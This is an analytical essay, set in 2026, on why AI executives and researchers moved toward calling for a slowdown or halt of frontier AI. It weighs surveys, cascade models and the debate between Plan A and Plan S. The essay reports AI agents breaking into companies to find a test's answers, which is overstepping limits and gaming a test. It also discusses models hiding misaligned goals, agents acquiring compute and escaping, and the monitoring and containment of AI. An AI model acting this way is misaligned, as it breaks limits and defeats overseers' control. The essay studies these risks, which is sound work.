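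Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies had long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Pachocki had just suggested that outside auditors could enforce safety bars, and a few days later Altman offered to let evaluators in. A company can invite auditors while opposing a law that requires them, but without the law it could later stop inviting them. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

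Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators access is the clearest case of an executive acting on what he said. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices. Their access doesn't slow AI development, but the companies could hardly verify a joint slowdown unless outsiders could see what each of them was doing.

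In July, Alexander had suggested alternatives to one company stopping alone, which he thought would slow the field by less than 10% because its researchers and investors would move to competitors. He wanted companies to state plainly that they would slow down if all the others did, even at the risk of a lawsuit under competition law. He also wanted them to lobby for a coordinated slowdown, persuade the public, and have staff work out the details. By September the executives had done much of the persuading, but OpenAI's lobbying against mandatory audits did not advance his other proposals.

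### What the US government did

The employees had addressed their request to the US government, and the Trump administration publicly opposed the idea behind it. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a strong objection to an American pause, but the July signatories had asked for an international effort because they did not want anyone to slow down alone. To answer them, Bessent would have needed a reason to think China would refuse even if the United States offered to stop too. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with.

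Donald Trump rejected pacing soon after Amodei's essay appeared, calling it a gift to China. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had just taken. About two weeks earlier, the administration had won unanimous support from the G20, a group of major economies, for guidelines favouring light regulation of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

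The administration had nevertheless been holding back individual models. Over the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two strongest models for several weeks, and it delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nolan described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. The interventions restricted who could use a finished model but did not affect how fast companies trained the next one. Still, officials were willing to restrain American companies when they thought a particular system was dangerous, which makes it harder to argue that any restraint would let China win.

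Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than the companies. His bill in Congress would bar superintelligent models altogether, whereas Amodei wanted AI to keep improving, but more slowly. A company could therefore support a slowdown and oppose the bill without contradicting itself.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. He also explained why he had never thought the answer was simply not to build AI. He believed that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Some people, he wrote, instead imagine that the chance is fixed, as in a roll of dice. MIRI's leaders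 would accept much of his list of factors, but they disagree with him about whether anyone now alive could be careful enough.

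## What best explains the changes of position?

The people and organisations that changed their public position did so over more than three years, and they gave different reasons for it.

| Who | Date of public change | Stated reason | Event just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | March 2023 | AI might become much more capable very suddenly | Release of GPT-4 |
| MIRI | January 2024 (Yudkowsky: March 2023) | Alignment research was too slow and time was short | Senate forum on AI |
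| Krueger | 2025 | Research had found no safe method and would not soon | No single event |
| Mowshowitz | October 2025 | The new statement was narrower than the 2023 letter | Publication of the statement |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | The world needs time to prepare | No single event |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | AI may soon automate AI research | OpenAI's disclosure of the break-ins |
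| Pachocki | 6 September 2026 | Alignment and monitoring are not good enough for full speed | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
| Coxon | 8 September 2026 | The companies are not acting responsibly | Pachocki's essay |
| Amodei | 12 September 2026 | Safety work needs time to catch up | Coxon's resignation |
| Altman | 12 September 2026 | Agreement with Amodei | Amodei's essay |
| Aguirre (Future of Life Institute) | September 2026 | The companies have lost control of their products | A summer of incidents |
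| Hinton | September 2026 | The risk of losing control is significant | A summer of incidents and calls to slow down |

The last column is weak evidence of causes. So much happened in September 2026 that anyone who spoke up then did so within days of something alarming. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out. Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI, and Axios reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. OpenAI disclosed the break-ins later in July, so the break-ins cannot have started the movement, though they probably helped it grow.

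Public opinion is also an unlikely explanation for the September statements. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but Fortune's report on it, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), appeared in October, after the statements. MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation encouraged by the public, because it said so at the time.

The reasons people gave mostly fit what they asked for. MIRI's leaders and Krueger had lost hope that anyone would find a safe method soon, so they saw little use in a few extra months and wanted a halt. Pachocki and Amodei thought safety research could still succeed if it had time to catch up, which is a reason to slow down. Distrust led people to different conclusions. Aguirre distrusted the companies and turned to governments, whereas some Anthropic employees, by Coxon's account, distrusted only their rivals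 and concluded that Anthropic had to develop advanced AI first.

### Did beliefs change?

If people changed their minds, they should have answered the same question differently before and after they changed position. Answers given in private would be better evidence, because people had little to gain from them. The public record contains few such before-and-after answers.

The best evidence points to the speed of AI progress. GPT-4 surprised some of MIRI's researchers, and Amodei dated his change to the rapid progress since about the summer of 2026. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote beside her signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the technology kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near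 term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The word "now" suggests he would not have said this earlier, at least about the near term.

Dean Ball seems to have moved further. In his debate with Max Tegmark, he put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. In an essay that Axios described in September 2026, he imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". The two statements are compatible, since agents could escape without killing many people. He had also joined OpenAI in between. But he was now describing how part of such a takeover might happen.

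Altman is harder to classify. He said the July break-ins were the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", as Axios reported, and that the world might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. This baffled Scott Alexander, who pointed out in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Altman had read all the literature on AI risk and should have expected exactly such an incident. Alexander has come to think that most people do not accept that an obvious problem will happen until it does. If so, someone can sincerely change position after an incident even if it taught them nothing new.

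### Or were the beliefs old?

A competing explanation is that people had been afraid for years and only became more willing to say so. Evidence for this would include earlier statements of the same fear, or people saying that others had made it easier to speak.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By November 2025, Scher and colleagues had quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Altman's description of superintelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A sudden discovery that AI is dangerous therefore does not explain Amodei's essay of September 2026. Krueger had been worried since 2012, and MIRI knew of people elsewhere who agreed with it only in private.

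Michaël Trazzi also claims to have seen private messages on the subject. He offered no evidence, but Alexander thinks the claim is probably true and guesses that the messages concern Hassabis's and Amodei's support for a conditional pause. If published with their dates, the messages would be much better evidence than the public statements.

Many of the executives and laboratory staff seem to have believed for years that advanced AI is dangerous, but their belief that little time is left is newer. Whether they think slowing down is possible may matter as much. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which AI researchers who thought human-level general AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. Either view could lead to the other, but someone who stops thinking the race is inevitable may start to support a slowdown without becoming more afraid.

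### How a letter can spread without changing anyone's mind

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a group's behaviour can change completely while its members' preferences stay almost the same. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he considered choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them. Each person acts once the number of others acting reaches that person's threshold, the point where the benefits begin to exceed the drawbacks.

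Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many signatures they must see before adding their own. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the employee with threshold 1, whose signature is then enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the letter stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Raising a different person's threshold instead would stop the letter at a different number of signatures.

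| Thresholds in the group | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 100 |
| The same, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| The same, but the person at 50 moves to 51 | 50 |

Someone who saw only the totals might think that the first group was full of worried people and the second had almost none. But if an incident alarms one of the two people in the second group with threshold 2 enough to lower that person's threshold to 1, the letter goes from one signature to 100, although only one person has changed.

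It is risky to treat every signature as a change of position. Far more laboratory employees signed the July 2026 letter than the October 2025 call for a prohibition, but the letter asked for much less, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and employees could sign anonymously. Each of these would make people more willing to sign even if nobody had become more worried about AI.

But the model does not show that this happened. Nobody has measured the signatories' thresholds, and a new belief that AI is dangerous would lower a threshold just as an employer's approval would. In Granovetter's example, people also act one after another and can see the running total. The organisers of the July letter published it with more than a thousand names, so most of the first signatories had no public count to follow, though they may have heard from colleagues who else was signing. Every signature counts equally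 in the example, but senior names probably mattered more than the total.

Real groups may also be less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome more predictable. In the stalled group, one person with threshold 2 might sign early on a whim, and the letter would start spreading again. They also examined how collective action can succeed when a group has only a weak interest in the result, which is another reason not to infer strong feelings from a long list of names. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, says that cascade models were popular in debates about the Arab Spring. The same difficulty arises there, because it is easy to fit thresholds to an uprising once it has happened.

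### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys help to separate what researchers believe from what they are willing to say publicly, because answering a survey is much easier than signing a letter. AI Impacts has run the longest series, led by Katja Grace. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal.

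| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 738, about 17% of those invited | Chance that the long-run effect of AI better than humans at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| October 2023 | 2,778, about 15% of those invited | The same | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | Chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

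The mean for the last question comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compared these researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The audience's median was about 50%, but people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are not typical, and the same caution applies to researchers who volunteer their estimates in public. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

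AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Public alarm rose sharply between the surveys, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, though Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original and added conferences held similar opinions. So the public warnings of 2023 do not seem to reflect growing fear across the field. Researchers did expect faster progress, giving even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than they had forecast in 2022.

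The 2023 survey also suggests why worried researchers might have kept quiet. In it, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who privately gave extinction a 5% chance could reasonably have expected colleagues to see a public warning as ignorant.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents which speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the worry about losing a race. Opinion was still split: 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. The question did not offer a halt as an option.

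*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, which is consistent with a real shift in opinion. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 survey asked what would make people optimistic and the new one asked what they favoured. The new figure also combines slowing with stopping, so those who want a halt could be a small part of it.

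Critics have questioned the AI Impacts surveys for years. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate concern. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median answer of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result, but the wording may still have prompted respondents to give higher numbers than they otherwise would have.

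A differently worded survey gave a different impression. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, too, respondents were most often concerned about false information. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

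### Do interests explain the timing?

A more cynical account is that companies called for a slower pace when it suited them. Large developers can afford audits that would burden smaller rivals. Export controls had just forced Anthropic to suspend two models, and it might have preferred predictable rules that also bound its competitors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises how powerful it is.

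If self-interest were the main cause, companies should support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves and avoid irreversible steps that are harmful to themselves. People with nothing to gain should be less alarmed. The record is mixed on the first point. OpenAI opposed state proposals for mandatory audits, which fits poorly with a plan to burden smaller rivals through regulation. It fits better with a simpler form of self-interest, in which a company expresses concern but keeps its freedom to act.

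The other predictions are less accurate. MIRI and Krueger had no frontier models to sell and asked for much more than the executives did. MIRI changed its strategy without knowing whether its donors would support the change. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Leahy's company was winding down when he took a job at ControlAI, which may explain when he changed jobs, but he had signed the pause letter three years earlier.

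OpenAI's training pause in July also counts against the theory that the danger was marketing. Alexander argued that a company would not invent an incident that made it stop training and lose money, though he promised to "eat crow" if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway. The pause is good evidence that the incident was real, but companies can still use a real incident to promote their own interests. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into, had used a freely downloadable Chinese model to investigate. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts praising the model's "heroic stand", and Hugging Face's business benefits when such models are popular. Alexander pointed out that the model had only analysed the records after the attack succeeded.

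The share offerings are weaker evidence than they first appear. Amodei published his essay about a month before Anthropic reportedly hoped to list, but a promise to improve its products more slowly could put investors off as easily as it could attract them. The executives' interests could be used to explain either a warning or a reassurance, so they don't explain either very well. Internal correspondence about the timing would be a better test. For now, those interests better explain what the executives left out, such as a measurable limit on their own training, than why they spoke.

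### A pledge that would test willingness

In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed asking researchers for a greater sacrifice than a signature. Each would promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory made the same promise. The author left both numbers open. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

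A secure website would check where each person worked but keep the names secret until enough people had joined. Until then, it would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory without naming the laboratories. The author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules.

The pledge would solve a problem that Granovetter's model illustrates. Suppose each of 100 people would act if 50 others did. Nobody acts, because nobody will go first. With a conditional pledge, all 100 can promise in secret, and nobody has to act until the others are committed too.

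A single laboratory could still block a pause. Nobody from Meta, xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, all of which were on the author's list, had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's count. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The commenter added that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve less. The author agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect.

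Participants would risk their jobs, and foreign researchers in the United States could have as little as 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. The author also had not fully worked out how to verify employees without alerting their employers.

The first step was to be a survey asking laboratory staff whether they would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, what stopped them. It would come closer than any existing survey to showing how many people are willing to act on their fears. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. The survey was still only a proposal, and it would probably need ethics approval from a university or similar partner first.

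## Why do other safety researchers reject or qualify a halt?

A researcher can believe that AI might kill everyone and still refuse to walk out, march or campaign for a treaty. Some think a halt would make a catastrophe more likely. Others would welcome one but doubt that governments would agree to it or keep to it for long.

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, raised both views in their 2023 debate about pausing AI. Participants included Rob Bensinger of MIRI; Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US; and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy co-founded, made one of the fullest cases against a pause. She thought governments could not achieve a worldwide pause, and that it would do more harm than good even if they did.

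### Does alignment research need stronger models?

Belrose argued that engineers almost never get something complicated right the first time. They build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would have left alignment researchers with nothing stronger to test their ideas on than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

Belrose expected a pause to return researchers to the conditions before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to study and so worked mostly on theory. She thought plausible but false ideas would then become orthodoxy because nobody could test them. As evidence she cited MIRI, which was at the forefront of that earlier work and later admitted that it had failed.

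She was much more hopeful about working on real models. Most children grow up reasonably kind, even though their parents cannot see or adjust the connections in their brains. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI, and training adjusts all of them together. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argued, training would probably weaken the plan, because the plan would not improve the model's score.

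MIRI answers that nobody knows how to read a goal in those numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo gave another answer in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said a clever enough model might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer had to. The developers would then see no error to correct.

MIRI's failure is also weaker evidence than Belrose suggested, because Nate Soares could not tell whether the theory or his own team was at fault. A halt now would not return researchers to the conditions of 2019, because MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models, which are far stronger than GPT-4.

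Researchers have since learned a lot from stronger models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, for instance from the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, but they have not gained the control Belrose expected. Jakub Pachocki agrees with her that alignment usually advances through the same work that makes models more capable. But Belrose had denied that alignment was falling behind, whereas Pachocki called for slowdowns in September 2026 because alignment was not good enough to continue development at full speed.

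Some people argued in 2023 for delaying a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months would be valuable. Scott Alexander wrote in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that this time had arrived. He expected AI to be even more helpful in a year, but argued that this is always a reason to wait another year and that at some point it will be too late. He wanted countries to start coordinating immediately because he expected coordination to take a long time.

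### Would progress resume in a rush?

Belrose also feared that developers could train far stronger models as soon as a pause ended, a problem known as overhang. Most proposals in 2023 did not restrict chip-making, and between 2006 and 2021 the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two and a half years. If that continued, a developer could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe came from sudden jumps of this kind, because the models people had already tested would be too weak to help supervise the new ones.

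At her rate, a six-month pause would let a developer buy only about 15% more computing power for the same money. Overhang was therefore a weak objection to the March 2023 letter, but it is a much stronger objection to a halt lasting decades.

Campaigners can answer this objection by extending the halt to hardware. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on better chips as well as on better methods, and governments could relax the limits gradually. Belrose doubted that they would, and expected the decision about relaxing them to become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

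Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he also worries that if countries agreed to slow down and the deal collapsed some years later, they might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. His group would let countries build new data centres, on condition that each side could destroy the other's new ones if the deal broke down. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether governments would wreck their own economies like this. Kokotajlo conceded that they might not if they thought the danger was fairly small, and that a country could then break the deal, betting that the others wouldn't carry out the threat.

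The researcher Tom Davidson has suggested banning new data centres while letting methods improve. If such a deal collapsed, countries would still need time to build the chips. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, but objected that nobody can uninvent a method. No developer has yet stopped long enough to test any of these predictions. The pauses OpenAI announced in August and September 2026 lasted two weeks or less.

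### What happens if one company or country stops alone?

Alexander estimated that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, and he meant this as a generous figure. Even that slowdown would require the company to leave its staff and chips unused and keep other developers from getting them. He thought it more likely that the staff would leave for competitors and the cloud providers would find other customers. The leading project might then have more talent and computing power than before, and progress could speed up. The most safety-conscious company would also have lost its influence over policy, and investors would learn from its collapse never to listen to people who worry about AI.

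Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, disagreed in an August 2026 comment that thezvi reproduced. He wrote that nobody at a frontier laboratory could rationally be working on more capable AI. He argued that when one person or laboratory stops, stopping becomes easier for the others. He added that this was not obviously true in every situation and that his conclusion depended on how dangerous things had become.

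In Katja Grace's game, a player facing an active rival should stop only if ruin is very likely. Irving can recommend stopping at a lower risk because he expects one player's decision to change what the others do. Alexander expects the others to hire the staff of a player that stops. OpenAI's pauses were too short to settle whether Irving or Alexander is right. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but said he was a lot less confident in his disagreement than two weeks earlier.

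Belrose made a similar argument about countries. If only some Western governments paused, she expected the least cautious researchers to move abroad or work remotely for foreign laboratories, and governments outside the pause to invest more to get ahead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

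The argument against stopping unilaterally is a good reason to doubt appeals such as Geoff Ralston's, which asked individual researchers to walk away, but it does not apply to MIRI's proposed treaty, which would bind everyone.

### Who would have the power to enforce it?

Belrose and another participant, Matthew Barnett, worried that governments might need a global authority to enforce a worldwide halt, one so strong that it could become a permanent tyranny. Belrose counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself. Dean Ball later raised a similar fear about a ban on superintelligence.

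A halt would probably require more surveillance over time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander wrote that an AI that needs a city-sized data centre to train today may one day need only hardware that a university can afford. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, in ten years one H100 chip could take about five hours to match a training run that once took 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft. They would restrict research to prevent this, but governments would then have to watch researchers as well as chips.

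Kokotajlo replies that an uncontrolled race is more likely to produce a dictator. If AI systems rapidly improve themselves, a company with a six-month lead might end up with an army of superintelligences that nobody else can match. Without such rapid self-improvement, a six-month lead is not enough to take over the world. He would also make developers publish how they train their models, so that nobody could secretly train one to be loyal to a president or a chief executive.

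A halt would prevent the same runaway lead, but the secrecy some of its supporters want would make such abuses harder to detect. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader proposed banning researchers from sharing discoveries. An author replied that a ban would slow AI but also make the public worse at judging whether a system was safe. The author was open to the idea if there were political will for it and someone could reduce that harm.

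In 2026 the US government held back several frontier models, with few rules and little transparency. This supports Belrose's distrust of officials who have power over AI. But the government did this without a halt in place, so rejecting a halt does not deny officials that power.

### Does asking for a halt cost influence?

Lisa Thiergart had argued inside MIRI that research would persuade officials and laboratory leaders better than campaigning would. A wider worry is that people who ask for something impossible lose the chance to influence what can be done. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% in the best of his scenarios to 75% in one where hardly anybody tries to prevent it. He thought most effort should go into the scenarios in between, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Someone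 who has publicly called for those companies to stop may find it harder to work with them.

Kokotajlo answers that nobody can predict what will be politically possible after AI has changed the world, especially from what is possible in Washington today. He has seen politicians reverse their position within two years. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he also told Axios that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good" to people who probably won't listen.

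Kokotajlo's experience since then suggests that large demands do not have to replace small ones. Less than a month after publishing its plan for a slowdown of more than a decade, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating American companies, including a minimum share of computing power for safety work. On 30 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

People who ask for less than a halt have not reliably won influence either, since Donald Trump rejected even Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. But this is one administration's reaction, and another government might treat a call for a slowdown very differently from a call for a halt.

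### How colleagues reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Alexander and Mowshowitz both recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to general readers, though they disagreed with some details and were much less certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. In his review, Alexander wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky was making a crazy long-term gamble by building up campaigns to pause AI, as he had done for alignment research when that field seemed crazy. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read, and Jakub Kraus thought the book's case rested on three unsettled questions.

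Clara Collier also worries about superintelligence, but *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, was harsher. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity will get only one shot at aligning superintelligence. Collier argued that this follows only if AI becomes superhuman so abruptly that studying existing systems teaches nothing about the next ones. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems. Yet the book has only two sentences on why the change would be abrupt. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his argument does not depend on an abrupt change, but Collier disagreed.

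Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, defended Yudkowsky in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that the AI in the book's story cannot improve itself much and still defeats humanity. He compared the situation to an asteroid found so late that there is time for only one launch. Earlier space flights would help, but there would be no second launch. Similarly, people can learn from weaker AI, but this does not give them experience with an AI able to take over the world. Weaker systems may also have no use for scheming, so it might first appear in a system that could succeed at it.

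Harms is right that gradual progress does not provide a second attempt. But people sometimes pass a test they can take only once, especially if they have rehearsed. The crew of Apollo 10 practised nearly everything except the landing two months before Apollo 11 reached the Moon. The value of rehearsing with AI depends on how closely weak systems resemble dangerous ones, and Harms admits that this is hard to predict. That uncertainty justifies serious worry but not near-certainty of failure.

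Collier also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares used evidence only when it suited them. They argue that AI will have alien values because developers grow it instead of designing it. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. One of the book's examples is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replied that such hostility had become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users, and that the motives behind AI's bad behaviour had so far been easy to understand. The 2026 break-ins partly fit her view, since the agents were looking for the answers to a test. But they happened despite three more years of work on the training methods that had curbed behaviour like Sydney's.

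Collier's last complaint was about the policy Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That is half the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. She wrote that mainstream safety groups consider such limits impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. Harms answered that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, that few people own so many, and that everyone could keep using existing AI. He thought the economy would grow less than it otherwise might, but not that anyone would become poorer. His view is too optimistic, because people who had invested in future AI could lose a lot of money. Scher and colleagues expect costs for industry and financial markets.

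Some reviewers doubted that extinction is nearly certain, but that doubt alone does not refute the case for a halt. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold: people build superintelligence, they fail to give it the right values, it seeks power, and the first failure is fatal. The risk is then 24%, which is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe but more than twice the 10% that Scher and colleagues think would justify a halt. To reject a halt at that level of risk, a critic needs one of the other objections or a better plan.

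### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project set out a rival plan in July 2026. It sorts the possible responses to superintelligence into five plans, which Alexander summarised.

| Plan | What happens | Time gained for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| D ("default") | Companies carry on as they are | None |
| C ("company") | One leading company or country spends its lead on safety | One to six months |
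| B ("belligerent") | One country sabotages its rivals' projects | Unknown, with a risk of world war |
| A ("agreement") | The leading countries agree to advance slowly and use AI for alignment research | A decade or two |
| S ("stop") | The leading countries agree not to make AI more capable at all | As long as the agreement lasts |

Plan S is close to MIRI's halt, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend Plan A, which would begin with a deal between the United States and China. After arranging to monitor each other's chips, the two countries would ban runaway recursive self-improvement and make frontier research public. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

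Huge numbers of these AIs would spend the following years on alignment. Nobody would have to trust them at first. They would run in guarded data centres, behind connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and human teams would keep testing the defences. Researchers would use the AIs' work to build more trustworthy AIs, and then let those do more. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause would continue if alignment was still unsolved.

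Life under Plan A would not seem slow. Plan A forecasts that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036 or 2037. It puts the chance of the plan, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers Plan A because he thinks every other plan is worse.

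He objects to Plan S mainly because he thinks the agreement would eventually break down. If people had learned little about alignment by then, the race would resume with the problem unsolved. He also worries that under Plan S a large enough hidden project might eventually overtake everybody, whereas under Plan A the open projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead of one. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulate while people wait for AI that could help prevent them. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades at most.

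Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had ever seen, but doubted it would work as written. He expects people who use AIs to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the AIs' honest advice would probably be to stop, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Still, he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance. One of Plan A's authors agreed in the comments that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

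### What the choice depends on

Supporters of the two plans agree that the present race is too dangerous. They differ on questions of fact.

| Question | Answer that favours Plan A | Answer that favours Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| How long can an agreement last? | A decade or two | Many decades |
| Can people get sound alignment research from AIs that match top experts? | Yes, if they guard them well | No, people would accept wrong answers |
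| Would regulators recognise a dangerous step? | Usually | Not reliably enough |
| Would a hidden project advance by itself? | Yes, so others must stay ahead | No, it would mostly copy the open ones |
| What could people do with extra decades? | Little that AIs could not do sooner | Make humans more intelligent |

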